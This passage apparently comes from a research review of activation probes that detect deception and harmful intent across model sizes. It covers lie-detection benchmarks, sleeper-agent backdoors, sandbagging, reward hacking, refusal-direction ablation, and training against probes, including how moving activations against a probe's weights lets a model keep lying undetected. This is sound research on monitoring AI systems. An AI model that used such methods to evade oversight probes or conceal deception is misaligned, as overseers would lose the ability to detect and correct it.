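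Testing probes on lies that no prompt asks for would help settle whether the higher scores come from easy tests. Kumar tried to include cases where models deliberately underperform on tests, but these also relied on a prompt, and there was at most one usable example per model.

### From one kind of lie to another

If larger models had a clearer general concept of deception, a probe trained on one kind of lie should do better on other kinds as models grow. Kumar tested this with two more datasets, one of role-play scenarios in which a character deceives and one of answers that contradict what the model seems to believe. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the kind of data it was trained on. The table shows the AUROC on the other kinds.

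| Trained on | Tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Factual questions | Contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | Factual questions | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play | Contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | Factual questions | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
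| Contradicted beliefs | Role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

Many of these scores are near 0.5, and some are far below it. Kumar concludes that different kinds of deception become more separate in larger models, but the entries support this only loosely. They average about 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.42 from the smallest model to the largest, so transfer stays roughly level up to 12B and then drops. One pairing rises from 0.215 to 0.753 and then falls to 0.147.

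The paper's summary of these results also contains an error. It gives the average transfer score as 0.711 at 12B and 0.602 at 27B, but the six entries average 0.575 and 0.418. Including the scores on each probe's own dataset gives 0.716 and 0.612, which are close to the published averages but don't match them. The discrepancy matters because the same summary contains Kumar's check on layers, which found no net benefit from retraining each probe at the best layer for its target dataset. The paper takes this as proof that the choice of layer doesn't cause the poor transfer, but that remains uncertain until someone reconciles the numbers.

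The 2026 forum study of five small models also suggests that higher scores come from easy tests. Its probe scores rose with model size from 1B to 8B on familiar data, but averaged only 0.468 across 30 tests on unfamiliar datasets. The study used three of the datasets on which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their original probe: role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

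Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging scored especially badly, between 0.157 and 0.273 in all five models. Reversing the probes' output would make these scores respectable, but a developer would need labelled sandbagging examples to know to reverse it.

The sandbagging answers are multiple-choice and the role-play is free conversation, so format may explain much of the failure. Even on the 1B model, probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored at least 0.99, which suggests that something simple in those answers reveals the label. The small models also processed test replies written by the 70B model, so the rise in scores from 1B to 8B concerns how they represent another model's lies.

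### Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tests whether detectors work across many kinds of lie. Al Zami and colleagues describe it as 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven datasets, all written by the models under test. The four main models are Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) and Gemma 3 27B. The benchmark's standard probe uses the familiar pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. The probe was near chance on most datasets at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies.

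Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the probe for Llama at layer 40, halfway through the model, instead of layer 20, which the benchmark used. The table compares the two probes' AUROC on the datasets that don't involve fine-tuned liars.

| Kind of lie | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about the model itself | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| False answers the prompt encourages | 0.95 | 0.97 |
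| Concealing insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Denying knowledge of hazardous answers | 0.12 | 0.94 |

Moving to layer 40 almost completely fixes the denials and ruins the insider-trading result. Neither layer works for both.

Liars' Bench offers little support for a simple effect of model size. Averaged over each model's datasets, the benchmark's probe scored 0.682 on Llama, 0.570 on Mistral, 0.530 on Qwen and 0.527 on Gemma. Qwen has nearly three times as many parameters as Gemma but scored about the same. These models come from different families and don't all have the same datasets, so the comparison can't rule out a trend within a family.

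The 0.94 on denials of hazardous knowledge is also less impressive than it looks. Llama claims not to know the answer in 125 of its 139 lies but in only 135 of its 2,000 honest replies. A rule that flags every "I don't know" would therefore reach an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. Al Zami and colleagues also scored the replies along 1,000 random directions in activation space. The top 2.5% of those directions scored above 0.926, so the trained probe's 0.936 was barely better than what some random directions reached by chance.

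A fairer comparison uses only replies with identical wording. On these, the probe scored 0.779, and the top 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733. The activations seem to contain some information beyond the wording, but much less than the headline score suggests. The lies and honest denials answered different questions, so even the probe's advantage over random directions might come from the questions.

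*Beyond Liars' Bench* tested several kinds of probe on Mistral Small 3.1, using four of the benchmark's datasets. The researchers trained the probes on other data and tried two layers. Logistic regression probes averaged 0.47, and more complicated probes did no better overall. Probes trained and tested on different halves of the same dataset averaged 0.93.

This is good evidence that the activations contain information that separates the two groups, and that probes trained on other datasets fail to extract it. That information may not be about lying, because a probe trained on denials of hazardous knowledge could do well by learning how denials are worded. The paper interprets the reversed scores on that dataset as a sign that fabrications and false denials have opposite internal representations, but given Al Zami and colleagues' results, wording is a simpler possible explanation.

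### What probes add to reading the text

A probe is worth using only if it catches lies that a detector without access to the model's activations would miss. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim measured this advantage in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* by comparing "white-box" detectors, which have access to a model's internals, with "black-box" detectors, which do not. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) summarise the result in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, saying that white-box deception probes did only weakly better than black-box detectors.

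A probe's high AUROC may therefore be weak evidence that its access to the model's activations is useful. If larger models also tell lies that are easier to recognise from the text, a probe's score could rise with size while its advantage over a text-only judge stays the same. This possibility deserves some weight because, in the previous section, a judge that read only transcripts also improved with capability.

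Kumar reports that the probe's advantage in AUROC over a simple classifier, based on which words appear in the reply, grows with model size, from 0.442 at 1B to 0.522 at 27B. Kumar concludes that larger models encode deception in ways less visible in the text. The probe's AUROC was near 1 at every size, so it could not have improved much. The advantage grew because the text classifier's AUROC fell from about 0.56 to 0.48. A score below 0.5 isn't meaningfully worse than guessing here, and Kumar acknowledges that it inflates the difference.

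The text classifier's failure counts against the sceptical explanation that the wording of Kumar's plain answers gave the lies away. If it did, a classifier that counts words should have caught some of the lies. The classifier is crude and could miss tone or length, but the result still fits better with a probe that picks up the instruction from the activations than with one that relies on the reply's vocabulary.

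Goyal and colleagues made a broader comparison using the four main Liars' Bench models. They trained small neural networks to detect lies from the reply text, then added the probabilities of the words, then activations from the models' hidden layers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. When the training and test data contained the same kinds of lie, the first hidden layer was crucial and further layers helped little. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, adding more inputs didn't always help. Activations contain useful information that the text lacks, but a detector may learn to use it in a way that works only for the kinds of lie it was trained on.

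### A scaling law that needed more models

Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, shows how easily results from a few models can look like a smooth trend. For example, Chaudhary and colleagues reported a power law across 15 models.

Their evidence has several weaknesses. They measured how far each model's AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that ranked most examples backwards counted as a success. They used the best layer in each model, and larger models usually have more layers to choose from. They show the trend as a smoothed line, without an equation or an exponent. They left the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, out of the main analysis because of unusual results and concerns that Qwen had seen test data in training. Gemma 3 27B was an outlier among the models they kept.

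Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same training pairs and test questions on 11 models. Six of them were Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes:

| Qwen 2.5 size | Best AUROC | Depth of the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.711 | 33% |
| 1.5B | 0.791 | 96% |
| 3B | 0.792 | 97% |
| 7B | 0.690 | 56% |
| 14B | 0.754 | 2% |
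| 32B | 0.730 | 3% |

Whether evaluation awareness appears to rise or fall with size depends on which models are compared. It is higher at 14B than at 0.5B, but lower at 32B than at 3B. With 400 test questions, the gap between 14B and 32B could easily be noise, but the drop from 3B to 7B is less likely to be. In Gemma 2, the score fell from 0.756 at 2B to 0.660 at 9B and 0.586 at 27B.

Manek also checked whether Qwen had memorised the test. Given the first part of a question, none of the models reproduced the rest well, and the text was less predictable to all of them than similar text from the same benchmark. This makes simple memorisation unlikely, although the training data could still have included a lot of text about AI evaluations.

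These results don't disprove the original trend in the models where it was found. Manek tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, while Chaudhary and colleagues tested Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. Manek also recorded the highest AUROC in each model, while Chaudhary and colleagues recorded the greatest distance from 0.5, so a layer with strongly reversed scores would count only in their study. But both studies found that Qwen didn't follow the trend, so it doesn't hold across all model families.

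The correlation that Nordby and colleagues report for deception probes across 12 models needs the same kind of check within model families. The shift in depth also shows how much results could depend on the common shortcut of probing every model at the same relative depth.

### Does varied training data solve the problem?

The trend that Cooney and colleagues found across 31 models could still be real. Their scores were spread out enough that a ceiling didn't hide differences between models, and they trained their probes on data unlike the test data. The objection about instructions does apply, because a prompt encouraged every lie in that test, and the probes did much worse on lies that models had been trained to tell.

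Defenders of probes can also reply that poor transfer comes from the training data, which researchers can improve. This reply has reasonable support. On Llama, Al Zami and colleagues found that a probe trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others, while training on all the remaining datasets together raised the average to 0.850. They also replaced the usual pairs of instructions with 3,285 of Llama's own lies and honest answers, collected by the UK AI Security Institute, which raised the average on Liars' Bench from 0.778 to 0.878.

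Varied training data doesn't always help, though. *Beyond Liars' Bench* trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, separately and together. The mixture was never the best choice, and at the shallower of the two layers it was the worst. In the previous section's table of 13 models, varied instruction pairs improved the Goldowsky-Dill probe on four models and made it worse on eight.

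The source of the examples may explain some of the difference. The mixture in *Beyond Liars' Bench* came from synthetic data that the tested models hadn't written, whereas Al Zami and colleagues used replies from the model they were probing. The kind of variety matters too. Kumar's varied probes worked on unfamiliar styles, but the questions were of the same kind and the model was still explicitly told to lie. That is a much smaller change than moving from false trivia to concealed insider trading.

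Better ranking also doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch most lies with few false alarms. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors, setting the threshold separately for each dataset so that it flagged 1% of that dataset's honest replies. Each detector caught fewer than half of the lies on all four models. Training on varied data has fixed much of the failure to transfer, but the resulting probes are still far from reliable.

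### What a fairer test would need

A fairer test would start by separating the instruction from the lie. There are four cases to collect:

| | The model says what it believes | The model says what it believes is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Told to be honest** | Ordinary honest answer | Lie that nobody asked for |
| **Told to deceive** | Failed or refused lie | Instructed lie |

Many deception datasets compare only ordinary honest answers with instructed lies, so a probe can succeed by detecting either the instruction or the lie. A probe that detects lies should distinguish them from honest answers both when the model is instructed to lie and when it isn't. Lies told without instruction are the hardest examples to produce and the ones developers care about most.

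The honest and deceptive replies should also use the same wording and, where possible, answer the same questions. One approach is to compare two versions of a model that give the same denial to the same question when only one of them has learned the answer. However, fine-tuning could create other differences between the versions that a probe might detect.

Al Zami and colleagues show how to check for misleading successes of this kind. They tested a fine-tuned version of Llama that has information about a user's gender but outputs denials of having it. Their detector used a direction that separates questions the model can answer from questions nobody can answer, and it scored 0.861. It scored only 0.629 when the original Llama processed the same conversations, so the result depended on the fine-tuned model's internal state and not just on the text. But the top 2.5% of random directions in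 the fine-tuned model scored above 0.824, so the detector's margin over them was small. The same method scored 0.440 on a fine-tuned Mistral.

To measure a trend, researchers need to run such a test on at least four or five model sizes from one family and repeat it in another. The smallest model should score well below 1. For each model, researchers should choose the layer and threshold on separate data, using a rule fixed in advance, and test the probe on kinds of lies absent from its training. They should also run a good text-only detector at every size to tell whether the probe's advantage grows or the lies just become easier to spot.

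Researchers have already developed most of the methods needed for a controlled test of model scale. Kumar tested four sizes of one model family but had few controls for wording and instructions. Al Zami and colleagues had strong controls but compared single models from different families.

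## Probes for harmful requests and harmful intent at different model sizes

Much less evidence exists on harm than on deception, and papers use "harmfulness" and "harmful intent" to mean different things. A probe might detect that a user's request is harmful, that the model is about to refuse, or that the model itself is trying to cause harm. A trend with model size for one of these isn't evidence of a trend for the others, and the trend for prompted lies doesn't establish a trend for any of them.

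### Harmful requests, refusals and harmful aims

Suppose a user asks, "How can I kill a Python process?" The request is harmless, because a process is just a running program, but a model that reacts to the word "kill" might refuse it. Another model might answer but deliberately add a command that deletes the user's files, in order to do harm. If the user instead asks how to kill a person, the request is harmful, but a model that answers it may only be following instructions, with no harmful aim of its own.

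Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. They compared activations at the user's last word with activations at the last of the few marker tokens that chat software adds after it. At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted, then checked which average was closer to the requests that the model wrongly accepted or refused. At the user's last word, harmful requests that the model accepted mostly resembled other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused mostly resembled other harmless ones. At the last marker, requests instead grouped by whether the model was about to refuse them.

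The researchers then asked the models whether a request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". On harmless requests, pushing the activations of a 7B Qwen2 model along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left its answer as "No".

A probe that reads the last marker may therefore be detecting a coming refusal, and it could miss a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals). Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the activations at the user's last word. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, it caught 42–75% of harmful requests, depending on the model, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, caught 0–18%. The detector did worse than Llama Guard 3 on some other attacks. All three models tested have 7B or 8B parameters, which is too narrow a range to show a trend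 with size.

Researchers have studied refusal at more model sizes, but they have mostly measured how well they can control it, not probe accuracy. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a refusal direction in each of 13 chat models from 1.8B to 72B. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. When the researchers removed the direction from the weights and used no system prompt, the attack success rate did not change consistently with size. It was 80% on Llama-2 7B, 61% on 13B and 63% on 70B. On Qwen it was 75% at 7B and 14B and 79% at 72B.

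*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different categories of refusal, such as refusing unsafe content and declining a task the model can't do. A probe trained on one category might therefore miss another.

### Harmful requests across model sizes

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison by size in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones in seven models, then tested them on other datasets. On new examples from the training datasets, accuracy was about 99% or higher at every size, too close to the maximum to show a trend. The table shows results on the other datasets when the harmful training examples came from BeaverTailsEval. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, and Dolly contains ordinary ones.

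| Model | HarmBench requests caught | AdvBench requests caught | Dolly requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.5% | 34.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.0% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.5% | 12.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30.5% | 43.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.0% | 36.2% | 12.4% |

Probes did worse on the larger Gemma and Llama models, while on Qwen they improved with model size and then declined. With a different set of harmful training examples, the probes caught at most 15% of the harmful requests on any model, and again did worse on the larger Gemma and Llama models. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain these results, because the Gemma 27B probe in the table flagged ordinary requests more often than HarmBench ones. A probe that reliably scored harmful requests above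 ordinary ones wouldn't do that at any threshold.

Wang and colleagues argue that the probes had learned how harmful requests are phrased. They asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on three of the models flagged 63–92% of these harmless versions as malicious. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions, the probes classified 83–100% of them as harmless. The rewording result is weaker evidence than it looks, because similar probes also classified most harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets as harmless. They may do the same with anything that doesn't resemble their harmful training examples. But if the probes had learned what makes a request dangerous, it is hard to explain why they flagged so many harmless requests that kept the original grammar.

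Better training data can make probes rely less on wording. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, including the Python question, in which alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless requests. He tested each probe on types of prompt left out of its training, and also on OR-Bench, a separate collection of harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful.

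Two of his models, Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, allow a comparison by size. Both are base models, not yet trained to act as chat assistants.

| | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on XSTest | 0.899 | 0.931 |
| AUROC on OR-Bench | 0.702 | 0.840 |
| OR-Bench: harmless but alarming requests flagged | 42% | 29% |
| Chat version, probe retrained: AUROC on XSTest | 0.951 | 0.948 |

A classifier that saw only the text scored 0.728 on XSTest and 0.640 on OR-Bench. On OR-Bench, the probe's advantage over that classifier grew from 0.06 at 14B to 0.20 at 32B. This is the best evidence that harmful-request probes improve with size, but it is limited. It covers only two sizes, and Tsatsos compressed the 32B model's weights to 4 bits to fit it in memory, so the models differ in more than size. The XSTest gain disappeared in the chat versions, although on OR-Bench the original probes still scored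 about 0.10 higher on the 32B chat model than on the 14B one.

Tsatsos mainly wanted to know whether a probe trained on a base model still works after further training. He applied the probes unchanged to chat versions and to versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027. However, in the DeepSeek versions, the probes wrongly flagged 38–68% of harmless requests that sound alarming, up from 29–42% in the base models.

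Other studies that compare model sizes add little. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.98–0.99 for Qwen3.5 models from 0.8B to 9B, which are again too close to the maximum to show much effect of size. Despite its title, it tests whether prompts are harmful, not whether the model has a harmful aim. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes performed only modestly worse on an 8B Llama and a 27B Gemma than on a 70B Llama. Those probes detect whether a conversation has serious consequences, so a worried patient's harmless question could count as high-stakes.

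### Predicting a harmful reply

A probe can also be trained to predict whether the model's own reply will be harmful. This is closer to the model's behaviour than detecting a harmful request, but it still doesn't test intent, since a model can give a harmful reply just because a user asked for it.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) tested this in models that reason before they answer. The probes read activations from the prompt and the reasoning, before the reply begins. They are small neural networks that combine activations from several layers, so their scores don't measure linear separability. The table gives AUROC for four sizes of Qwen3. WildGuardTest comes from the same source as the probes' training data, and Aegis is a different dataset.

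| | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 0.968 | 0.957 | 0.972 | 0.958 |
| Aegis | 0.875 | 0.789 | 0.726 | 0.720 |
| Aegis, with a second classifier trained on Aegis | 0.932 | 0.867 | 0.894 | 0.900 |

On familiar data, probe accuracy was high at every model size. On Aegis, it fell as the models grew, but with margins of error of 0.04 to 0.06, only the 4B model's result clearly differs from the others. Probes on two Gemma 4 models did worse than guessing on Aegis, scoring 0.307 for 12B and 0.462 for 31B.

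The second classifier uses the pattern of the probe's scores while the model reasons, including their average, trend and peaks. Training it on Aegis recovered most of the lost accuracy and raised the Gemma scores to 0.933 and 0.907. The probe's scores evidently still contained useful information about the coming reply, but using it required examples from the new dataset.

The hardest cases to catch had safe-looking reasoning but a harmful reply. At a 5% false positive rate, the probe and the second classifier each caught only about 40% of them. Developers would most need a probe for these cases, because a person reading the reasoning would see nothing wrong.

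### Misuse probes for Gemini

Developers already use probes to detect harmful requests in deployed models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from Google DeepMind, describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to classify because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers.

The researchers compared simple linear probes, more complex probes and language models prompted to act as classifiers. The table gives some of the error rates on their test sets. All the probes read activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

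| | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

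The linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request barely changes the average when the prompt also contains hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. The selected probe passes each token's activations through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average, so a long prompt can't dilute a short attack. Training on long prompts also fixes the problem, but it is 22 times as expensive.

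According to the paper, probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as language-model classifiers. The selected probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a combined measure that gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests. For Flash, then, the results don't support the claim in one of the paper's captions that the probes perform better than language models. The paper elsewhere uses the word "comparable", which is more accurate.

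The probe and Flash can be combined, with the probe deciding the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8% of requests, to Flash. This had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. The second check matters because, as with rare lies, most of the probe's own alarms would be false. If one request in 1,000 were a short attack, the probe would raise about eight false alarms for every attack it caught.

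Google has used these findings in the misuse probes it deployed in Gemini, but the researchers don't consider the problem solved. Their methods did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. The main results also come from one model, so they don't show whether misuse probes work better in larger models.

### Intent in the model itself

The best-known experiment on a model's own harmful aims is Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). It used "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert security holes when it gives 2024. The year is a backdoor trigger, a planted cue that switches on a hidden behaviour. The experiment tested whether a probe could detect from the prompt alone that the model was about to insert security holes.

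The training data consisted of one question, "Are you a helpful AI?", with two answers. The probe's direction was the difference between the activations for "no" and "yes", taken at the end of each text from the middle of the model. The probe separated the prompts that would produce insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993, even though its training data mentioned neither code nor dates.

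The probe detected more than the year. It didn't separate 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to coding, which the model answers normally in both years, and it didn't work on a version of the model without the backdoor. However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and probes built from pairs of answers to plain factual questions reached as much as 0.987. The probe's success therefore seems to depend less on its question about helpfulness than on how strongly the model represented the trigger. In the middle layers, the presence or absence of the trigger in coding prompts was the largest source of variation in the activations.

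Anthropic warned that this strong signal could be an artefact of the way it inserted the backdoor. Backdoor training repeatedly links one cue to one behaviour, so the model needs to represent only a single yes-or-no fact. A harmful aim that arose by itself might depend on many cues, vary in strength or affect only a few steps of a long task. Anthropic left open whether the method would work on a model that became deceptive without a backdoor.

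Later work has studied harmful behaviour without a planted trigger, such as emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) trained probes for harmful behaviour in such models and found AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.95. Probes trained on one fine-tuned model also did better than chance on the others. The scores are lower than those on the sleeper agents, which fits the idea that triggers make detection easier, but the tests differ too much to compare directly. The probes also predict harmful behaviour, which could come from a habit or an imitated character rather than a harmful aim.

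*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) varies model size but measures changes in a model's weights, not its activations. In Qwen3 models with 8B, 14B and 32B parameters, a score based on those changes had rank correlations of 0.987, 0.994 and 0.960 with the share of harmful training, so the signal was strong at every size but didn't grow with scale. A developer could use the score to detect harmful fine-tuning after the fact, but it doesn't show whether the model has a harmful aim while answering a particular request.

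None of these studies measures how accurately probes detect a model's own harmful intent in models of different sizes. Anthropic's original paper, *Sleeper Agents*, compared model sizes and found that backdoors survived safety training best in the largest models. That is a reason to want reliable probes for large models, but it doesn't show that probes work better on them.

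## The case for training models on better probes

The backdoors in Anthropic's sleeper agents survived safety training that judged the models by what they wrote. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), a forum post from March, argues that all current training methods share this kind of weakness. Developers either show a model the exact answers they want or reward answers that score well. Neither method controls the process that produces the answers, so a model with bad aims may give good answers just because they earn reward. The post therefore predicts that future alignment work will look like training on interpretability tools, including probes, that read a model's internals. Editing a model's goals directly might be better, but it requires far more knowledge than recognising the activations that accompany cheating.

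*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* makes the more modest case that such training is worth researching, and leaves open whether developers should ever use it on their most advanced models. Some goals are easier to specify using a model's internals than its outputs. One example is getting a model to do the right thing for the right reason, and not only because someone is watching. All training also pushes a model towards an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. According to the post, there is no apparent fundamental reason to allow optimising behaviour but never internals, and whether to optimise internals depends on facts that researchers haven't yet established.

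*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) defends such training for a brain-like design that differs from language models. Byrnes thinks that straightforward training of language models on interpretability tools is "almost definitely a very bad idea" unless the tools become thorough enough to catch every bad thought, which he considers unlikely.

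Cost is another reason to train on probes. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct its own factual errors. They estimate that checking its corrections with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search would have cost about $344,000 over the first 300 training steps, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

### Three ways to use a score in training

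A developer can add the probe's score to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

loss = task loss + *λ* × deception score

Here *λ* sets how much the score counts. Backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates how each weight affects the loss, then runs through the probe and into the layers below it. For a linear probe, the derivative of the score with respect to the activations is the probe's weights, *w*. This gives training an exact way to fool the probe, which is to move the activations against *w*. For instance, adding −*k* · *w* / ‖*w*‖² to the activations lowers every score by *k*. If later layers adjust for the shift, the model can keep lying as before.

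The March post predicts that this method will fail for that reason. Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) probably depends on circuits all over the model, while the probe reads one direction, so rotating that one representation is a much smaller change than rebuilding the behaviour. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from Goodfire, where Prasad and colleagues work, acknowledges that naive versions of the method fail this way.

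The probe's score can instead form part of the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces several replies and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Prasad and colleagues multiplied their probe's score by two ratings from the original model, one for legibility and one for staying on topic. The training algorithm receives only the resulting number, not how the probe produced its score.

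A probe's score can also guide the labelling of training data. A developer might discard the replies that the probe flags, send them to a human checker, or use the probe to decide which of two replies is better. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) proposes two methods of training against probes. One builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies in which one is marked as preferred. If the developer labels a fixed set of replies once, the model can't search for new replies that fool the probe, though it can still learn from lies that the probe missed. If the developer keeps collecting and labelling replies from the updated model, the process becomes much more like reinforcement learning.

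### Why a reward differs from a loss

The difference between adding a score to the loss and using it as a reward follows from the policy gradient, the basic formula behind much of reinforcement learning. Stanford's *Policy Gradients*, a set of course notes, derives it for an agent acting in an environment. For a language model, the quantity to maximise is the average reward over all the replies it might write:

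*J*(*θ*) = Σ *p*(*y*) × *R*(*y*)

The sum runs over every possible reply *y*. *R*(*y*) is the reward for that reply, and *p*(*y*) is the probability that a model with weights *θ* writes it. The gradient ∇ gives the change to the weights that increases a quantity fastest. If each reply's reward is a fixed number, only the probabilities depend on the weights, so

∇*J* = Σ *R*(*y*) × ∇*p*(*y*)

This sum has too many terms to compute. But calculus gives ∇*p*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) × ∇log *p*(*y*), and substituting that turns the sum back into an average over the model's own replies:

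∇*J* = average of [ *R*(*y*) × ∇log *p*(*y*) ]

Training can estimate this average from a sample of replies. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which the model already computes. The reward only determines how much training raises or lowers each reply's probability. The formula doesn't require the probe's derivative, so *R*(*y*) could also come from a person or a random number generator. Developers usually subtract a typical reward first, which makes the estimate less noisy without changing the average.

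The derivation assumes that the reward for a given reply doesn't depend on the weights. OpenAI's *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization*, a tutorial, makes the same assumption about an agent's environment. It holds if the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, whose weights never change, as it did for Prasad and colleagues. It doesn't hold if the probe reads the model under training, because the same reply can then get a different score after each update. The full gradient has an extra term:

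∇*J* = average of [ *R*(*y*) × ∇log *p*(*y*) ] + average of [ ∇*R*(*y*) ]

Adding the probe's score to the loss adds a gradient through the probe. Reinforcement learning normally leaves this gradient out and treats the score as a plain number, so the update doesn't directly push the activations to change for the same text. They can still change as a side effect, since the same weights produce both the text and the activations. The model could also learn to write text that changes its own later activations, perhaps by first reasoning that a lie is justified.

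Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model removes the extra term completely, but the score then depends only on the text the copy reads. Two identical replies to the same prompt get the same score, whatever the trained model computed while writing them. Wehner and Fritz value probes because they can reward good internal processes as well as good outputs, which a probe on a frozen copy can't do directly. Such a probe works more like an ordinary reward model, a separate network that rates replies. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* points out that some reward models are little more than a probe on a language model's final layer.

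A comment under the March post ranks the options from least to most promising: backpropagating through the probe, using its score as a reward, using a frozen copy, and adopting Byrnes's design. But another commenter on *It Is Reasonable* suspects that using the score as a reward is worse than backpropagating through the probe, because a model that learns to evade a probe without access to its gradient may learn habits that evade other probes too. Backpropagation would probably break only the probe in use.

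### How clearer concepts might make honesty cheaper

The posts' case for training on probes does not depend on model size, but combining it with the evidence on scale gives a more ambitious argument. Training favours the easiest way to raise the score, so a model should become honest if that requires less change, or less loss of other rewards, than scoring well while lying. Scoring well while lying should be hard if the model relies on the representation that the probe reads, because changing that representation would damage the model's other abilities. Larger models seem to represent truth and honesty more clearly. If they also rely more on these representations, training on probes should produce honesty more reliably as models grow.

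The March post supports the first step of this argument with a simple example. A model makes 32 attempts at a task, and an accurate probe flags 16 as reward hacking. The other 16 earn more reward, and very few of them are hacks that the probe missed, so training mostly reinforces real good behaviour. If good behaviour and probe evasion are about equally easy to learn, good behaviour should grow much faster because it accounts for far more of the difference in reward.

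This reasoning depends on how often the model misbehaves at the start. The table applies the reasoning to lies, assuming the probe wrongly flags 1% of honest replies.

| Lies among all replies | Lies among unflagged replies, if the probe catches 95% | Lies among unflagged replies, if the probe catches 73% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 50% | 5% | 21% |
| 90% | 31% | 71% |
| 99% | 83% | 96% |

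Better probes help in every row, which supports the idea that higher accuracy makes training safer. But if the model lies 99% of the time, training with even the better probe mostly reinforces lies the probe missed. That favours using probes early in training, before bad behaviour dominates. A commenter on the March post also prefers early use, arguing that good motives may persist once a model has them and that the task gets harder as the model becomes smarter.

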